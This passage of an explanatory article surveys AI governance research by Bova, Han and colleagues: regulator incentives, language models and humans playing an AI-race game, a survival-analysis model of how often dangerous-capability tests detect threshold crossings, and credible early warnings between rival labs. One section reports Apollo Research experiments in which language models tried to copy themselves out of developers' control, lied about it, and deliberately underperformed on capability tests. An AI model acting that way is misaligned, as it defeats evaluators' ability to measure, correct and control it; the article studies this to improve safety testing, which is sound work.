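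The group had more success when users in the model trusted AI only if its regulator had a good reputation. Regulators get their funding when people adopt AI, so a lax regulator loses income. As with a Vigilant Incentive, the regulator earns money by being good at its job, whether or not it finds violations. This works as long as enforcement costs less than the funding it protects.

Users would need to know which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) considers whether journalists and other commentators could tell them. Commentators in the model have their own interests, and can either pay to investigate developers or regulators, or save the money and risk being wrong. The paper concludes that the media could act as a "soft" regulator where formal regulation is missing, provided that good reporting is worth its cost. Bova is one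 of 18 authors, again listed alphabetically.

Bova had a more prominent part in a companion paper, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2025), as one of three equal first authors on a team of 18. In it, language models play the user, the developer and the regulator. The team wrote it during a workshop on modelling AI governance, for which Han had a small grant from the Future of Life Institute, according to the acknowledgements in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025).

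The results depended heavily on the language model. In single-round games, OpenAI's GPT-4o showed more trust and compliance when users could take a regulator's reputation into account. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, showed the opposite pattern, with users refusing to trust and developers breaking the rules. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesized that training data might explain some of the departures from theory. Because the two models' results differed so fundamentally, either model is a poor guide to how real users and regulators would behave.

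### Testing the race on people

The race model behind the auditing research has since been tested with human players, in a Teesside project on safe development behaviour that began in 2023. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Bova did not co-author.

Online participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize, but could lose everything with a probability that grew with the share of unsafe choices. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

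The main planned comparison was between 60% and 90%. With a speed advantage of 1.5, Han's earlier model puts 60% inside the dilemma zone and 90% above it, so it predicts that players will switch from unsafe to safe choices. An evolutionary model of the experiment itself predicts an equally sharp change at its standard settings, from 98% unsafe choices to 2%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference. Their model fitted the data better once they allowed much more randomness in how players learn, but they chose those settings after seeing the results. Players also have little time to learn by imitation in a game of about nine rounds, so the experiment tests the model's predictions for individual players better than its account of long-run change.

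The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Both findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and neither shows cause and effect.

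If companies behave like these players, an auditor who changes the odds of losing the prize may deter them less than the Teesside model predicts. But stopping one unsafe company might also keep its rivals from acting unsafely. The experiment had no auditors, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Han and Fernández Domingos co-wrote the paper, but Bova did not. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its choices were only weakly related to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

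The group also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that wasn't among the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make sensible-looking moves without correctly following the state of the race, which is another reason for caution about the 2025 results with GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

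## Testing for danger and warning rivals: research since 2024

The auditing model in *Both eyes open* assumes that a good auditor catches an unsafe company at a fixed rate, 60% in the main example. In practice, that rate depends on which tests the auditor has and whether they still work on more capable systems. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), released as a preprint in December 2024, models the testing itself. Bova again contributed the idea, the software, the analysis and the first draft.

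The paper is about dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. Some developers have policies that depend on the results. In 2023, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed that each developer should name in advance the dangerous capabilities that would make a system too risky to train further or release. These policies are voluntary, with no explicit penalty for breaking them. They also can't work if the tests miss those capabilities.

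### How the model works

The three researchers place all dangers on a single scale of severity. A system's true position on the scale is hidden. Evaluators test for many levels of danger and take the highest level they detect as their estimate. Tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

Test sensitivity, written r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. It is a rate per unit of the scale and not a probability, so it can be greater than 1. For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, the tests must find nothing anywhere between ŷ and the true level, y_t. Multiplying together the chances of finding nothing on each small stretch of the scale gives:

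F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower, and the integral is the total sensitivity of the tests between the two levels. A total of 1 leaves a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a total of 2 leaves 14%. The good auditor's 60% detection rate in the earlier model corresponds to a total of about 0.92. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long a machine takes to fail or a patient to die, but here progress in AI replaces time.

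In the paper's main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and the true danger rises by 1 per time step. Bova and his co-authors compare two sets of tests, each with the same sensitivity at every level. Their results fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which give the following:

| | Strong tests (sensitivity 2) | Weak tests (sensitivity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate when the true danger is 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
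| Chance of having detected the crossing when the true danger is 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Chance of having detected it when the true danger is 7 | 98% | 63% |
| Chance of still having missed it when the true danger is 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Average delay, if the tests detect it | 0.5 steps | About 1.5 steps |

On average, the strong tests underestimate the true danger by 0.5 and the weak ones by nearly 2, so both make systems look safer than they are. Bova and colleagues call this shortfall bias and describe it as positive, although their formula, the estimate minus the true level, makes it negative.

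The model also assumes that test results persist. If a test misses a danger in one system, it will miss the same danger in the next, so only tests for newly reached levels provide new information. In a footnote, the three describe an alternative in which tests above the current estimate have a new chance to detect the danger in each new system. The weak tests would then have a 22% chance of still missing the crossing after two steps, instead of 37%. The three chose the more pessimistic version because it is simpler to calculate. Which version is more realistic depends on why tests miss dangers, since a badly designed test will probably miss the same danger again, but a test that missed it by chance may not.

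### Gaps in the tests

Suppose evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for the gravest dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The strong tests have a total sensitivity of 2 between levels 5 and 6 and another 0.4 between 6 and 10. Their chance of never detecting the crossing is exp(−2.4), or about 9%, compared with exp(−0.9), or about 41%, for the weak tests.

The weak tests' average delay falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only the crossings that the tests detect, and they now miss many that they would have detected late. A government that judged its tests by how quickly they had raised past alarms could conclude that they had improved.

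The gap also distorts the trend. By the paper's formula, when the true danger rises from 6 to 10, the average estimate from the strong tests rises only from 5.5 to 6.4, so AI systems would seem to have almost stopped becoming more dangerous. In one of their six scenarios for policymakers, Bova and colleagues describe a similar case, where measured danger grows more slowly while funding for new tests falls. Nobody can then tell whether the slowdown is real, so the researchers recommend giving priority to testing.

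If evaluators instead concentrate on the gravest dangers, sensitivity is 0.1 for danger levels below 6 and high for levels above it. The strong tests are almost certain to detect the crossing eventually, but detection takes about 1.4 steps on average instead of 0.5. The tests are nearly useless for tracking danger before that point. When the true danger rises from 6 to 7, the average estimate jumps from 1.5 to 6.0, so a system can seem fairly harmless until it passes the threshold.

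The paper warns that the estimate can fall behind when systems quickly become more capable, and that alarms can come late when evaluators have tested well below the threshold but not above it. Raising the threshold makes the second problem worse. If the threshold were 8 and sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above level 6, both sets of tests would miss the crossing 82% of the time. A lower threshold gives the tests more chances to detect a crossing, but it would also restrict developers sooner.

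### Competition and the testing budget

Bova and his co-authors argue that competition tends to leave the most serious dangers untested. An AI product becomes more attractive as more people use it, so the first company to release one has a large advantage. A company that can guess its rival's release date may treat that date as a deadline and keep testing short. Fast progress also leaves evaluators less time to build tests for the next systems, which is a particular problem if tests for more serious dangers take longer to design.

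The three simulated what happens when funding for new tests starts high and then falls under this pressure. At first, evaluators can build tests for dangers somewhat beyond current systems, and their estimates improve. Later, the systems outgrow the tests, and a large gap opens just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because the early success could convince people that they understand the risks.

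The three assumed that competition causes funding for tests to decline, based on earlier race models and some tentative evidence about the industry. For example, METR had far fewer resources for testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release than METR's own example protocol called for. The simulation shows only what such a decline would do to the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the general concern, warning that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a competitive disadvantage. It also finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. The size of the gap depends on how quickly testing budgets would shrink, which neither source shows.

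Competition could also encourage some kinds of testing, because developers want their products to look safe. But Bova and his co-authors point out that this incentive favours tests for risks that shrink as systems improve, and those tests reveal little about dangers that grow with capability.

Evaluators with a limited budget have to choose between tracking danger in current systems and watching for a distant threshold. If they test only near their current estimate, they will tend to aim too low, because that estimate is usually below the true danger. They then use the low result to choose where to test next, and the shortfall grows. If they test only around the threshold, they may see no upward trend and conclude they have plenty of time. They could also miss harms below the threshold, especially if several moderate capabilities are more dangerous in combination.

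An invented example using the paper's formula shows why splitting the budget makes sense. The threshold is again at 5, and evaluators have a total sensitivity of 6 to divide across the whole scale.

| Where the tests go | Average estimate when the true danger is 5 | Chance of having detected the crossing when the true danger is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All below the threshold | 4.2 | 0% |
| All above the threshold | 0 | 91% |
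| Spread evenly | 3.4 | 70% |

Spreading the tests evenly keeps most of the benefit of each extreme, because the first tests at any level help more than later ones. Bova and colleagues likewise recommend that a fixed budget for each period cover tests both near the current frontier and for graver dangers. They don't calculate the best split, which would depend on how fast danger is rising and how much harm a late alarm would cause.

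They also warn against delay. To have a 90% chance of detecting a crossing by a given level of danger, evaluators need a total sensitivity of 2.3 between the threshold and that level, or 4.6 for a 99% chance. Evaluators who start halfway through the available time have to build the same tests twice as fast. They will also have less evidence about the trend, so they are more likely to build tests for the wrong level.

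### From the model to real tests

A single scale can't represent how dangerous capabilities combine. Bova and his co-authors expect the greatest risks to come from systems that can, for example, plan far ahead, deceive people and collude with other AI systems. Bova has also contributed to research on groups of AI systems. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as one of 44 authors of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), whose first author is Lewis Hammond.

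Tests in the model also never give false positives. These would matter a great deal because the estimate is the highest danger that any test reports. If 100 independent tests each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless system would set off at least one of them 63% of the time. Estimates in the model never go down, so a single false alarm would leave the estimate too high until the true danger caught up. Real evaluators would have to confirm an alarm before acting on it. Among the barriers to good testing, the three list the related risk that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss a genuine warning as a false positive, then spend its effort on new tests that justify the dismissal. Because every alarm in the model is genuine, the model can't help anyone decide when such a dismissal is reasonable.

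AI systems may also underperform on purpose. Bova and colleagues discuss experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in which language models sometimes tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control and often lied about it when questioned. Some also deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The three suggest that a skill such as deception might be hard to detect when a system has only partly learned it, easier once the system uses it widely, and hard again if the system learns to hide it from evaluators. In the model's formula, sensitivity depends only on the level of danger being tested, so the model leaves out the possibility that a test that worked on last year's system will fail on this year's, which is one of the failures evaluators have most reason to fear.

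Nobody has yet fitted the model to real tests. METR reports how often a system completes various kinds of task, and Apollo reports the percentage of responses that show scheming. Neither number is a detection rate for a given level of danger. To convert them, researchers would need to run experiments on each test's reliability, which Bova and his co-authors left to future work. The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 are therefore only illustrative. The finding that gaps above a threshold are harmful is more reliable than any of the percentages.

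The paper's policy scenarios depend even less on exact numbers. In one, past systems have turned out to be more dangerous than their first tests suggested, danger is approaching the threshold, and developers are about to release a more capable system. The three propose that a government could require developers to scale up in smaller steps, or seek a coordinated pause. In another, AI is transforming the economy and doing far more good than harm, but nobody has properly tested for the most dangerous capabilities. They advise the government to restrict AI in critical infrastructure and to demand strong evidence of safety before anyone automates such systems. These responses assume a government that won't accept even a moderate risk of catastrophe, but a government more worried about losing the benefits of AI could reasonably choose differently.

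### Getting a rival to believe a warning

A good test helps little if nobody acts on the result, and a developer that slows down alone may lose the race. Bova's doctoral research now deals with this problem. In its 2026 appeal, Modeling Cooperation announced research on what happens when someone reveals secret information about AI risks and on how to make such early warnings more credible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes some people's expectation that a limited disaster would make developers more cautious, because a disaster doesn't by itself change what a developer gains by winning. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. In the paper's model, a disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough to prompt measures such as legal liability or a windfall clause. A warning from a test can come before anyone is harmed, but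 it is also easier to dismiss.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. It names no author, so it can't be credited to Bova. It describes two labs that set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position. It also finds that a lab can destroy trust by selectively disclosing evidence to make a risk look worse, and that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it.

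An invented example, separate from that model, shows why verification might matter so much. Lab B thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI systems has a dangerous flaw. The flaw would reduce B's payoff by 10, and a safety project that prevents this would reduce it by 4, so the project is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of a flaw is above 40%. Lab A has better tests and always warns B if it finds the flaw. But A also benefits when B slows down, so it sends the same warning when there is no flaw.

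In 100 such cases, B receives 20 true warnings and 80 false ones. B therefore learns nothing from a warning and ignores them all, including the 20 true ones. If B can check the evidence and expose more than 50 of the 80 false warnings, the remaining warnings are true more than 40% of the time and B should act on them.

Suppose B would also lose its position in the race, worth 3, by doing the safety project. The total cost is then 7, so B needs to be at least 70% sure, and it must expose at least 72 of the 80 false warnings. Competition makes B harder to convince, even with the same danger and evidence. If both labs agreed to do the project together, B would keep its position and again need to expose only a little over 50.

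Checking a warning is hardest for a lab that is far behind, because it may not have a system capable enough to reproduce the result. The leader could share more of its evidence, but a test result that reveals a dangerous capability also shows how advanced the leader's system is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. An independent evaluator with access to both labs' systems could confirm the warning while keeping other details private. The labs would have to trust the evaluator, and like the auditors in Bova's earlier model, it would need a good reason to look hard and report honestly.
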